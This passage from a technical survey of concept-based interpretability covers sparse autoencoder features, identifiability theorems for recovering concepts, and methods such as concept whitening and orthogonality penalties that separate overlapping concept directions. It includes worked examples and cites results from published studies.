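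Some concepts' regions contained another concept's region, as the region for "animal" should contain the one for "dog", even though these clusters had no hierarchy. The region for an inner cluster covered 92 to 95 per cent of its neighbour further out, while the outer neighbour's region covered 70 to 73 per cent of the inner cluster. This is because a flat boundary that faces outwards and includes an inner cluster also includes whatever lies further out in that direction. An apparent hierarchy of features may therefore come from the encoder rather than from the concepts' meanings.

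They then tested real nesting with 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of tokens. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so the true hierarchy is known. For each prefix, they considered the features that covered at least 70 per cent of the prefix's tokens and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5 per cent of the features chosen for single letters came close to matching their letter. One feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and many seemed to represent roughly "this letter near the start".

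Only 0.8 per cent of 58,104 nested prefix pairs kept the strict order, in which the broader feature's tokens include all of the narrower feature's tokens. In 39 per cent, both prefixes led to the same feature, and in 29 per cent, neither feature contained the other. Tokens starting with "tw", for example, ended up under "w" instead of "t".

Spelling is a hard test, because a language model may have little use for exact first letters. The mismatch shows that the features don't follow these labels, but they may still be meaningful. In 70 per cent of the pairs where one feature's tokens mostly fell within those of another fairly specific feature, the broader feature was a sensible category, such as news media for Reuters and CNN. However, most features' tokens fell only within those of a very broad feature.

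### What happens to a curved concept?

Bhalla and colleagues asked how SAEs represent a concept manifold, their term for a concept whose values lie on a curve or surface. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a small fixed group of features spans the space that contains the manifold, and the amount of each feature changes smoothly along it. Two features for the axes of the weekday circle would be close to this. In tiling, by contrast, separate features cover separate stretches of the manifold, like the seven features for single days. In dilution, many overlapping features represent the manifold together, with no compact group among them.

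In toy data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, TopK SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes when about four features were active per input. With fewer active features, the shapes broke up across unrelated groups of features, and with more, they became diluted.

They then trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and kept only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. None captured the manifolds compactly, since reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features had passed the number of dimensions a manifold needs. When representing calendar years, most SAEs had some features that followed the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that represented the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" could correctly describe one of these features without showing that the years form a timeline.

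Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs the activations well must preserve their shape somewhere in its features, so the main difficulty is finding which features belong together. They tried five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Measures based on which features are active together grouped them correctly, but the cosine between dictionary vectors, the usual measure of overlap between CAVs, did not.

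Nine features are too few to show which measure is best. But when they applied their grouping method to a whole SAE, it recovered the temperature and colour manifolds without labels. It also found a manifold they had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They regard such grouping as a workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing and blur the groups.

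### Do the features match human concepts?

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which learn from labelled concepts. Both describe an activation as a sum of concept vectors, each in an amount that can't be negative, so the vectors that either method can build form a cone. For example, we can build (2, 1) by adding (1, 0) and (1, 1), but we can't build (0, 1), because that would require subtracting (1, 0) from (1, 1).

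If an SAE has found the concepts that people labelled, its cone should contain the bottleneck model's concept vectors. Rocchi and colleagues call the share it can reproduce coverage. They also measured how well the SAE's feature amounts predict the bottleneck model's concept scores, as R², where 1 is perfect. As a check, they ran the same tests on SAEs with random weights. These are the results for ImageNet:

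| Network | Coverage: trained SAE | Coverage: random SAE | R²: trained SAE | R²: random SAE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The random SAEs had far higher coverage. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random vectors point in all directions, so their cone contains almost anything, and they advise against using coverage alone. They still count high coverage in favour of standard and JumpReLU SAEs, which reached about 0.73 on bird pictures with ResNet-50, compared with 0.25 for TopK. But a random SAE scored 0.65 on the same pictures, so high coverage is a weak reason to prefer standard and JumpReLU SAEs.

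Coverage is probably also low because the bottleneck model's vectors detect a concept, while an SAE's dictionary vectors describe it, and the two can be almost perpendicular. An SAE could therefore represent a concept well and still have a coverage near zero, which would fit the trained SAEs' high R².

R² is more useful here, but it also needs a baseline. On bird pictures, the trained SAE for ResNet-50 had an R² of 0.96 and the random SAE had 0.85, so most of the apparent agreement with human concepts didn't require the SAE to learn any features.

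### The case for SAEs

The main argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to test for. A TCAV user who doesn't suspect that a classifier relies on rulers won't collect pictures of rulers. Hindupur and colleagues cite SAE features for the Golden Gate Bridge and sycophantic phrases in language models, the shadows of dogs in vision models, and binding sites in protein models. An SAE is also trained to reconstruct the whole activation at once. If a picture shows stripes and grassland, both features can contribute to the same sum, whereas two separately trained CAVs may both be credited with the same activations.

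Features can also be useful in combinations that nobody has labelled. Zhang and colleagues found two features in Gemma-2-2B, one for forms of "add" and one for verbs about sorting, that were active together on "add", "insert" and "delete". When they left tench out of an SAE's training data, combinations of the remaining features could still partly detect it.

Leading laboratories still use SAEs in late 2026, but decomposing a whole model into interpretable parts is no longer their priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's shift from that goal towards nearer-term safety work, and Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called SAEs a valuable tool in June. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*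 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool that translates activations into text. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

Some researchers now doubt that a learned dictionary is necessary. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret, but at least 99 per cent are after ordinary improvements to the architecture. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models have short, predictive descriptions. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword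 search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Using neurons instead of SAE features would avoid having to choose an SAE, but neurons have the same geometric limit. A ReLU neuron, like a feature of a ReLU SAE, is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate only concepts that such a boundary separates.

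## When can the true concepts be recovered at all?

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn very different features just because they start from different random weights, as Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. Better training can fix this only if the activations determine a single answer. Concepts are called identifiable if any two sets of concepts that fit the data and the stated assumptions are the same up to harmless changes. Changing the order or scale is harmless, since it makes no difference whether "stripes" is feature 1 or feature 7, or whether it runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Mixing stripes with grassland is harmful because the resulting feature no longer represents a single concept.

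### A round cloud and a square one

Suppose the objects in a set of pictures differ only in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂. The two are independent, each follows a standard normal distribution, and a layer stores them as its two activations. The density of the activations is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points is round. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

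u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

These are also independent standard normal variables. The first runs from "small and dark" to "large and bright", and the second from "large and dark" to "small and bright". Someone with only the activations could report either pair as the concepts, or a pair at any other angle, and more pictures would not help them choose.

The true axes can be recovered under some other distributions. If size and brightness are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the cloud is a square whose sides are parallel to the axes. The rotated variables are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. When u₁ is at its maximum of 1.41, u₂ must be 0, but when u₁ is 0, u₂ can be anything from −1.41 to 1.41. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore searches for directions whose values are independent. It finds the concepts if they are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian,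 and the activations are an invertible linear mixture of them.

Squires and Ravikumar prove a general rule that covers both cases. A change to the concepts leaves the answer ambiguous only if the assumptions still allow the resulting distribution and another allowed way of turning concepts into activations can undo the change. With Gaussian concepts and linear mixing, rotations meet both conditions. Sparsity can also rule out rotations. If each activation combines at most s concept vectors, the data cover all such combinations, and any 2s of the vectors are linearly independent, then the vectors are identifiable up to order and scale. Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce the linear independence condition.

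### The impossibility theorem

ICA recovers the concepts from the square cloud only because it assumes linear mixing. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independence is not enough without some such restriction. Take two or more independent concepts z whose distribution has a density. There are then infinitely many invertible maps f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every new variable depends on every old one:

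∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j.

The proof turns each concept into a Gaussian variable, rotates the result and then undoes the first step. Suppose size and brightness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an object's size increases from 0.5 to 0.84 while its brightness stays at 0.5. The corresponding Gaussian values go from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The rotation moves (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), and converting back gives (0.76, 0.24). Only the size changed, but both new variables moved away from 0.5. A model that generates pictures from the new variables can first convert them back to size and brightness, so it produces the same pictures as the original model.

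Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to separate concepts without labels. The random seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

The theorem does not rule out recovery when there are labels, several related datasets, or known limits on how concepts produce the data. It covers only independent concepts, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. A TCAV user has labels, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Pictures labelled "large" and "small" would distinguish size from "large and bright", as long as brightness didn't vary with size.

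### What a trained encoder adds

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) ask in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* which concepts can be recovered from a trained network without labels. One of their examples is a classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, apparently because most jack-o'-lantern pictures are dark. An explanation can reveal this only if it separates darkness from the other concepts.

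They assume that the activations e are an invertible linear mixture of the concepts that generated the picture, e = Dz, and look for a matrix M such that Me gives the concepts back up to order and scale. They analyse four methods:

| Method | Condition on the concepts | Condition on the encoder and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | D preserves lengths and angles |
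| ICA | Independent, at most one Gaussian | D is invertible |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | None | Each concept changes different pixels, and the encoder is faithful |
| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | None | Concepts change the pixels in perpendicular ways, in proportions that vary between pictures, and the encoder is faithful |

A faithful encoder satisfies e = Dz, and its output doesn't respond to changes in the image that no concept could cause. DMA and IMA work with dependent concepts because they use the encoder's gradients instead of the distribution of its activations.

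Suppose a picture of a bird has one wing pixel and one head pixel. The gradient for wing colour is (1, 0) and the one for head colour is (0, 1). If we mix the concepts into "wing plus head" and "wing minus head", the gradients become (1, 1) and (1, −1). DMA rules out this mixture because both gradients involve both pixels. IMA can't rule it out from this picture alone, because the two gradients are still perpendicular. But if the wing's gradient is (2, 0) in another picture, the mixed gradients are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their dot product is 3, so IMA rules out the mixture too. If the ratio between the lengths of the wing and head gradients is the same in every picture, IMA can't identify the true concepts. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky divided into "left sky" and "right sky", which could equally well be divided into "upper sky" and "lower sky".

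Consistent with the theory, on two artificial datasets, each suited to one method, only the matching method recovered the concepts perfectly. Concepts were harder to recover from ordinary trained encoders. Leemann and colleagues tested this on Shapes3D, a collection of rendered objects with six known properties, after making two of the properties correlated. DMA gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons, but in those 11 it scored only 0.51 to 0.75, where 1 means a perfect one-to-one match.

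On a classifier trained on the same collection, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37 without correlations. With the strongest correlation, ICA scored 0.41 and DMA 0.44. The classes depended on only four of the six properties, and only on coarse versions such as "blue or red" against "yellow or green", so the exact size of an object was of little use to the network. But the theorems require all six properties to be recoverable from the activations. This requirement may be the main obstacle to applying the theorems to classifiers, which learn to discard information that doesn't help predict the class.

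### Recovering only the chosen concepts

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, try to recover only chosen concepts, not everything that varies in the data. They assume that every picture x comes from a point z in a latent space through an invertible, differentiable map, which may be highly non-linear. They also assume that each chosen concept is linear in that space, so its strength is a · z for some vector a. The data consist of one general collection and several filtered ones, each selected for particular strengths of one or more concepts, with Gaussian errors in the selection.

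The unknown map affects all the collections in the same way, so it cancels out when we compare them. If one collection selects for a strength of b, then

log(p_b(x)/p(x)) = −(a · z − b)²/(2σ²) + constant,

where p_b(x) and p(x) are the densities of the picture in the filtered and general collections, and σ² is the variance of the selection errors. A classifier trained to tell the collections apart can estimate the left side. One filtered collection isn't enough, because strengths equally far above and below b give the same value. With a second collection selected for b′, subtracting one equation from the other leaves

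(b − b′)(a · z)/σ² + constant,

which is the strength of the concept up to scale and shift.

Recovering one concept therefore requires three collections, and recovering n concepts typically requires n + 2. Earlier results needed about one collection for each dimension of the latent space, so five concepts in 1,000 dimensions now require seven collections instead of about 1,000. The concepts' vectors must be linearly independent, and the selected strengths must vary enough. For any two concepts, there must also be one collection selected for the first but not the second, and another selected for the second but not the first.

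In simulations with two to four concepts, the recovered strengths closely matched the true ones, with an R² of 0.94 to 0.99. For language models, Rajendran and colleagues assumed that training had already produced a space in which truthfulness is linear, and used the theory to improve a method for steering LLaMA towards truthful answers. Accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 25.7 to 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.8 per cent for a difference of averages. This is modest evidence that the steering method is useful, but it doesn't show that the model's concept of truth was recovered, because the existence of that linear space, the hardest part to establish, was assumed.

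### Comparing classes

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) don't assume linearity in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*. They assume that pictures are labelled by class, that a smooth invertible map takes concepts to pictures, that concepts are independent within each class, and that different classes involve different concepts. In their example, sharks and turtles both live in the ocean, but sharks are predators with sleek bodies and turtles have shells.

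If we draw a link from each class to each of its concepts, this description has five links. Suppose a method learned "predator mixed with ocean" in place of "predator". The mixture would vary with the turtle class as well as the shark class, which would add a sixth link. The theorem allows only descriptions with no more links than the true one, so it excludes this mixture. But replacing "predator" with "predator mixed with sleek body" adds no link, because both concepts belong only to sharks. Replacing "ocean" with "ocean mixed with predator" also adds no link, because "ocean" is already linked to both classes.

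So comparing two classes separates the concepts found only in one class from all the concepts of the other, but not from each other. Adding a class of sleek fish that eat only algae would isolate "predator", because the turtles and the fish would then cover every other concept between them. Recovering all the concepts requires a set of classes that isolates each one in this way. Zheng and colleagues note that this condition fails for dog breeds that share features such as "barks" and "furry" but have none that distinguish them. The theory still guarantees recovery of any other concepts that the classes distinguish.

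The assumption of independence within each class seems the least realistic. Larger turtles are heavier, for example, so size and weight are still related among turtles. On real pictures, the method found variables such as sleeve length and heel height. These look sensible, but the true concepts are unknown, so Zheng and colleagues could check whether the method had recovered them only in the simulations. They also trained new models for this purpose, so they did not test whether an existing classifier contains the same variables.

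### How many labels does it take?

If a representation already has one variable per concept, labels are needed only to work out which variable is which and how to convert it. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) derive how many this takes in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*. Their method predicts each labelled concept from all the variables, with a penalty that favours using few of them, and then finds the best one-to-one matching. To estimate the conversion with an error of at most E, it is enough to have

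n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ))/E²

labelled examples. Here d is the number of variables, p is the number of terms used to convert each one, σ² is the noise in the labels, δ sets the allowed chance of failure, and c depends on how correlated the variables are. The number of variables enters only through a logarithm. With p = 1 and δ = 0.05, going from 10 variables to 1,000 increases the required number of labels by only about 80 per cent.

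The guarantee requires very weak correlations, below about 0.07 in the simplest case, but the method also worked with much stronger ones in simulations. The quality of the representation mattered more. In a simulated time series with ten concepts, 20 labelled examples were enough to match every variable correctly with a representation called DMS-VAE, but 41 per cent of the matches were wrong with another, iVAE. With 10,000 labels, every iVAE match was correct, but the matched variables predicted the concepts with an R² of only 0.28, compared with 0.77 for DMS-VAE. Using labels to find the variable closest to each concept doesn't separate concepts that are mixed within one variable.

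### Concepts that always occur together

Suppose a layer adds the vector e₁ when a picture shows stripes and e₂ when it shows grassland, and every picture shows both or neither. Then we can learn only the sum from the pictures, say e₁ + e₂ = (1, 1). The two vectors could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), or (3, −2) and (−2, 3). More pictures of the same kind, however many, would let us estimate the sum more precisely but would not help us divide it into the two vectors.

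Without noise, a single exception, meaning a picture of stripes without grassland, would be enough to determine e₁. With noise of variance σ² in each activation, the average of k exceptions estimates e₁ with an error variance of σ²/k. If σ = 1, the typical error is 1 with one exception and 0.1 with 100. If only one picture in 1,000 is an exception, collecting 100 of them takes about 100,000 pictures. Recovery is possible in principle with any exceptions at all, but in practice its precision depends on the number of exceptions, not the size of the dataset.

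The requirements of Rajendran and colleagues and of Zheng and colleagues both ensure that such exceptions exist, as collections or classes that involve one concept without the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for language models. One type of autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts, and under certain assumptions it provably recovers the concepts that vary. If sentiment and topic always change together within the pairs, it can't recover them separately.

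Assuming disjoint mechanisms could also help. If a bird's wings and head always have the same colour, they still occupy different pixels, and an encoder's gradients may distinguish them. But a network trained only on such birds may not represent the two separately. Leemann and colleagues found that DMA no longer did better than an autoencoder's own variables once the correlation between two concepts exceeded 0.85, possibly because the autoencoder had merged them.

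### The data's concepts and the network's concepts

Most of these theorems concern the concepts that generated the data. An explanation of a trained network must instead describe the variables that the network computes, which may not match those concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. It can make every decision correctly while classifying pedestrians as red lights. A method that reported "pedestrian" and "red light" as separate concepts would misdescribe this network, even though the two are distinct in the street.

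The paper gives a formula for counting such solutions. With these two concepts, there are four possible situations, and the system should stop in three of them. It can identify each of those three as any of the three and still stop, so 3³ = 27 assignments of concepts give perfect decisions, and only one is right. Training the same concepts on a second task, driving an ambulance that may ignore red lights but not pedestrians, reduces the number to four. Labels for the concepts themselves could rule out the three wrong ones. High accuracy on a task is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the intended concepts.

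Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining always gives the same one up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if it also matches the true factors behind the data. They proved that if training fully determines a network's outputs, it also nearly determines the activations in its intermediate layers, up to rotations, reflections and shifts. The remaining error is at most proportional to

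√(2L + L²),

where 1 + L limits how much the later layers locally stretch or shrink distances. The bound loosens quickly: the square root is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that L is difficult to measure in practice. ICA can then remove most of the leftover rotation, if the activations have suitable non-Gaussian components.

This is useful for explaining trained models, because a direction that changes with every retraining is a poor candidate for a concept. But a stable direction can still have the wrong label. Nelson and colleagues extend their result to the true factors only for models that reconstruct their inputs perfectly, and only under a further condition on how the data are generated. Classifiers don't reconstruct their inputs, so the extension doesn't apply to them.

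With a trained network, we can change the activations and observe the output, which gives us evidence that a fixed set of activations lacks. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. In the round cloud of sizes and brightnesses, no direction stands out. But if the network's logit is 3z₁, changing brightness (z₂) has no effect on it, so the test singles out size (z₁). If the logit is z₁ + z₂, the same test singles out "large and bright", because the network uses that combination, even though size and brightness vary independently in the pictures.

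## Can overlapping concept directions be separated?

Suppose aeroplanes and sky each appear in half the pictures of a probe dataset, and 90 per cent of the pictures show both or neither. Even if the network stores the two concepts at right angles, the concept vectors computed as differences of averages will have a cosine of 0.98, as in the earlier example. To remove such overlap, researchers have retrained the network so that its axes match the concepts, or adjusted the vectors afterwards. They have also left the network and vectors unchanged and divided the credit between the concepts.

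### Changing the network

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced one of a network's normalisation layers with a layer that transforms each activation a in three steps:

1. **Centre.** Subtract the mean activation μ.
2. **Whiten.** Multiply by a matrix W that gives every coordinate a variance of 1 and removes all correlation between coordinates. This requires WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the activations.
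3. **Rotate.** Multiply by a rotation Qᵀ, chosen so that pictures of each concept score as high as possible on that concept's axis.

The transformed activation is QᵀW(a − μ), which subtracts the mean μ from the activation a, whitens the result with W, and then rotates it with Qᵀ. Whitened data stay whitened under any rotation. Training alternates between the network's main task and updating the rotation, which happens once every 20 batches and uses a separate set of labelled concept images.

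Separating the concept directions had little effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues started from four trained scene classifiers and needed only one more pass through the training data. The largest change was in ResNet18, whose accuracy fell from 54.5 to 53.9 per cent, while DenseNet161's rose from 55.3 to 55.5 per cent.

One measure of separation divides the average cosine between pictures of different concepts by the average within each concept. Whitening a late layer of ResNet18 lowered this ratio from 0.94 to 0.35 for seven concepts. Training the layer to classify the concepts without whitening lowered it only to 0.85, so a layer can distinguish concepts well without placing them at right angles.

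Before the division, the cosine between different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. An average of 0.74 across seven concepts means their activations share a large component. Subtracting the mean activation over those pictures would remove it without whitening, so the comparison doesn't show how much the decorrelation contributed.

Decorrelation can even mix concepts that were separate. Suppose the network's first activation is 1 for an aeroplane and 0 otherwise, and its second does the same for sky. With the proportions above, whitening followed by the best rotation gives the aeroplane axis the score

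z = 2.98 × aeroplane − 1.49 × sky − 0.75.

An aeroplane in the sky scores 0.75, but one in a hangar scores 2.24. Empty sky scores −2.24, and a picture with neither aeroplane nor sky scores −0.75. The axis now partly encodes the absence of sky, although the original activation didn't. More training can't fix this, because two axes that matched correlated concepts exactly would be correlated themselves.

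Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest giving related concepts a shared group of axes and decorrelating only the groups. Their pictures show why the label of an axis still needs checking. When they whitened an early layer, the highest-scoring pictures for "airplane" mostly showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. In later layers, a picture of a sunset moved up the same axis, perhaps because the network uses sky to detect airplanes.

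Removing correlation doesn't remove every kind of dependence. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a whitened network to decide whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left "is 3" without an axis. The network passed the checks that Chen and colleagues had used, but they could still predict all three concepts from every axis they tested.

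One reason is that the checks summarise each axis as a single number, while the next layer receives a map of values for it. Another is that uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other. Some of this shared information is unavoidable here, since a digit that is a 1 can't be a 2. Still, Mahinpei and colleagues found that the whitened concepts did not correctly show how important each concept was for the task.

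Whitening also changes the network, which is acceptable while someone is still building it. But an auditor who whitens a model already in use would be explaining the changed version rather than the original.

### Changing the vectors

Erogullari and colleagues leave the network alone and compute the vectors for all the concepts together. They start from pattern-based CAVs. For one concept, the loss is

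L_CAV = Σ ‖a − tw − b‖²,

where the sum runs over the pictures, t is 1 with the concept and −1 without it, w is the vector and b is a constant. They then add a penalty for vectors that aren't perpendicular:

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

Each row of C is a concept vector of length one, so CCᵀ contains the cosines between every pair of vectors. CCᵀ would equal the identity matrix I if all the vectors were perpendicular. For aeroplanes and sky, the penalty starts at 2 × 0.98² = 1.92 and falls to 0 when their vectors are perpendicular. The setting α determines how much the penalty counts, and a further weight can increase the penalty for selected pairs.

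They define a concept's orthogonality as one minus its average absolute cosine with the other concepts. If a concept has cosines of 0.9 and −0.3 with two others, its orthogonality is 1 − (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4. Because of the absolute value, opposite vectors also count as entangled. The method therefore separates even mutually exclusive concepts, whose vectors we would expect to have negative cosines.

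The main example is "beard" and "necktie" in CelebA. Both appear mostly in photographs of men, and their ordinary vectors are nearly the same. After 300 rounds of fine-tuning with the penalty, the vectors for all the concepts were almost exactly perpendicular in both VGG16 and ResNet18. The same happened on images of synthetic birds in which most types of beak appeared with a particular tail 70 per cent of the time.

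The average AUC for detecting the concepts fell only slightly. In one test on CelebA, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 produced perpendicular vectors and slightly raised AUC. With a much larger α, detection collapsed, because any perpendicular vectors, including random ones, satisfy the penalty. The change in AUC also varied by concept, with "pale skin" gaining the most and "young" losing the most.

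AUC is a weak check here because the test pictures contain the same correlations as the training pictures. A vector for "young" that partly detects the absence of grey hair may score well for that reason, so a lower AUC could mean a better vector. Testing on pictures in which the concepts vary independently would be more informative, and such pictures are easy to make with synthetic birds.

The applications provide better evidence. When Erogullari and colleagues added the ordinary "necktie" vector to faces in an image generator, the faces also gained moustaches and glasses. The perpendicular vector added the necktie with much less effect on these other features, at least in the examples they show.

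They also tested the removal of a shortcut. They put a timestamp on 40 per cent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 per cent of the others, and trained a network to recognise blond hair. A white box appeared in half the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without one. They then removed the timestamp's direction from the network's activations:

- **With the ordinary vector**, accuracy improved slightly when every test picture had a timestamp, but dropped sharply on clean pictures.
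- **With the perpendicular vector**, accuracy was good on both.

This is a convincing case for the method, because a timestamp and a box are separate objects that the experimenters had made to coincide.

### Are perpendicular vectors the right ones?

The penalty can produce the right answer. For aeroplanes and sky, the differences of averages are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and the nearest perpendicular pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), exactly as the network stores them. But this depends on the symmetry of the example. If the network responds twice as strongly to sky, the differences become (1, 1.6) and (0.8, 2). Scaled to length one, the nearest perpendicular pair is then

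- aeroplane: (0.95, 0.31)
- sky: (−0.31, 0.95).

Each perpendicular vector is 18 degrees from its true concept direction. If the output depends only on aeroplanes, with gradient (1, 0), the sensitivity to sky is −0.31 when it should be 0. It was wrongly positive with the original sky vector and is now wrongly negative. A perpendicular pair stays perpendicular however we rotate it, so requiring the vectors to be perpendicular can't identify the right pair.

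Separating the vectors one at a time also leaves errors that depend on the order. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest removing unwanted components from a CAV with a method similar to the Gram–Schmidt process, which subtracts from each vector whatever it shares with the earlier ones. In the symmetrical example, keeping the aeroplane vector at (1, 0.8) and subtracting the shared part from the sky vector changes the sky vector to (−0.18, 0.22). The aeroplane vector still has a sky component, and the sky vector now has a negative aeroplane component. Starting with sky would reverse the two errors.

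The result is also wrong when the network's own vectors aren't perpendicular. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0) and "mammal" is (0.71, 0.71), where the second coordinate represents what distinguishes mammals from other animals. The nearest perpendicular pair is (0.92, −0.38) for "animal" and (0.38, 0.92) for "mammal". A step along the new "animal" vector lowers the second coordinate, so an output that depends only on that coordinate would appear to fall as a picture becomes more animal-like.

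Researchers usually want concept directions to be perpendicular so that they can change one concept without changing another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states that two features can change independently only if their directions are perpendicular. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives perpendicularity from the requirement that changing one concept must not affect the prediction of another. In that derivation, adding a concept moves the activation exactly along the vector that detects that concept.

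If one vector describes a concept and a different one detects it, right angles between the concepts are unnecessary. Suppose stripes move the activation by (1, 0) and grassland moves it by (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. We can detect stripes with (1, −0.75) and grassland with (0, 1.25):

| | Stripes detector | Grassland detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Add stripes | +1 | 0 |
| Add grassland | 0 | +1 |

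Overlapping concept directions can be separated, so that each concept changes only its own reading, if each detecting vector is perpendicular to the other concepts' describing vectors. This is possible whenever the describing vectors are linearly independent, a requirement that limits how many concepts a layer can separate this way. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space, where they can't all be perpendicular and changing one necessarily affects others.

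Statistical independence concerns how often concepts occur together in the data, whereas a right angle between their vectors concerns how the network stores them. Size and brightness can vary independently in a set of pictures and still have overlapping vectors, and aeroplanes and sky can be strongly correlated but have perpendicular vectors. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that concepts should be defined by having perpendicular influences, not by statistical independence. This is a proposed definition of a concept, so it can't show that "beard" and "necktie" ought to have perpendicular vectors in a given network.

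### Does less overlap mean fewer side effects?

The cosine also leaves out how often two concepts matter at the same time. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between two features of a sparse autoencoder as

cosine × how often both are active × the average product of their amounts when both are active.

If the amounts are always 1 when a feature is active, two features with a cosine of 0.8 that are active together in one picture in 10,000 have an interaction of 0.00008. Two features with a cosine of 0.1 that are active together in half the pictures have an interaction of 0.05, which is 625 times as large. A positive interaction means the features reinforce each other in the reconstruction, which isn't necessarily harmful.

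Zaigrajew and colleagues compared overlap with side effects directly. They computed vectors for 39 CelebA attributes in DINOv2 and removed each attribute's direction from pictures that didn't show the attribute. The side effect is the resulting loss of accuracy in classifying the people as male or not. These are averages over the attributes:

| Vector | Highest cosine with another attribute | Accuracy lost (points) |
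|---|---:|---:|
| Support vector machine | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Difference of averages | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| Weights from how well each activation detects the attribute | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| The same weights, computed on SAE features | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Less overlap goes with less damage in the first three rows, but not in the last two. In the last row, the attributes' vectors were almost identical, yet removing them did practically no harm. This is probably because the classifier hardly uses that direction, and removing an unused direction is harmless whatever concept it is labeled with.

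A vector can also do little damage because it removes little of the concept. In a test with another model, SigLIP, Zaigrajew and colleagues added watermarks to pictures and then tried to undo the loss of accuracy this caused. The support vector machine's vectors overlapped least, but they left 39 and 69 per cent of the loss in place in two versions of the task, compared with 11 and 19 per cent for the difference of averages.

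### Dividing the credit

Rane and colleagues think forced orthogonality addresses only one consequence of a more basic mistake, which is analysing each concept on its own. Their alternative, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome, such as the diagnosis the network predicts.

It first uses partial least squares, a statistical method for linking two large sets of correlated variables. One set contains the layer's activations, H, and the other contains the concept labels and the outcome, C. The method finds unit-length weight vectors u and v that maximize the covariance between Hu and Cv. It then subtracts what this pair explains and repeats the search, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1 per cent of the total squared covariance.

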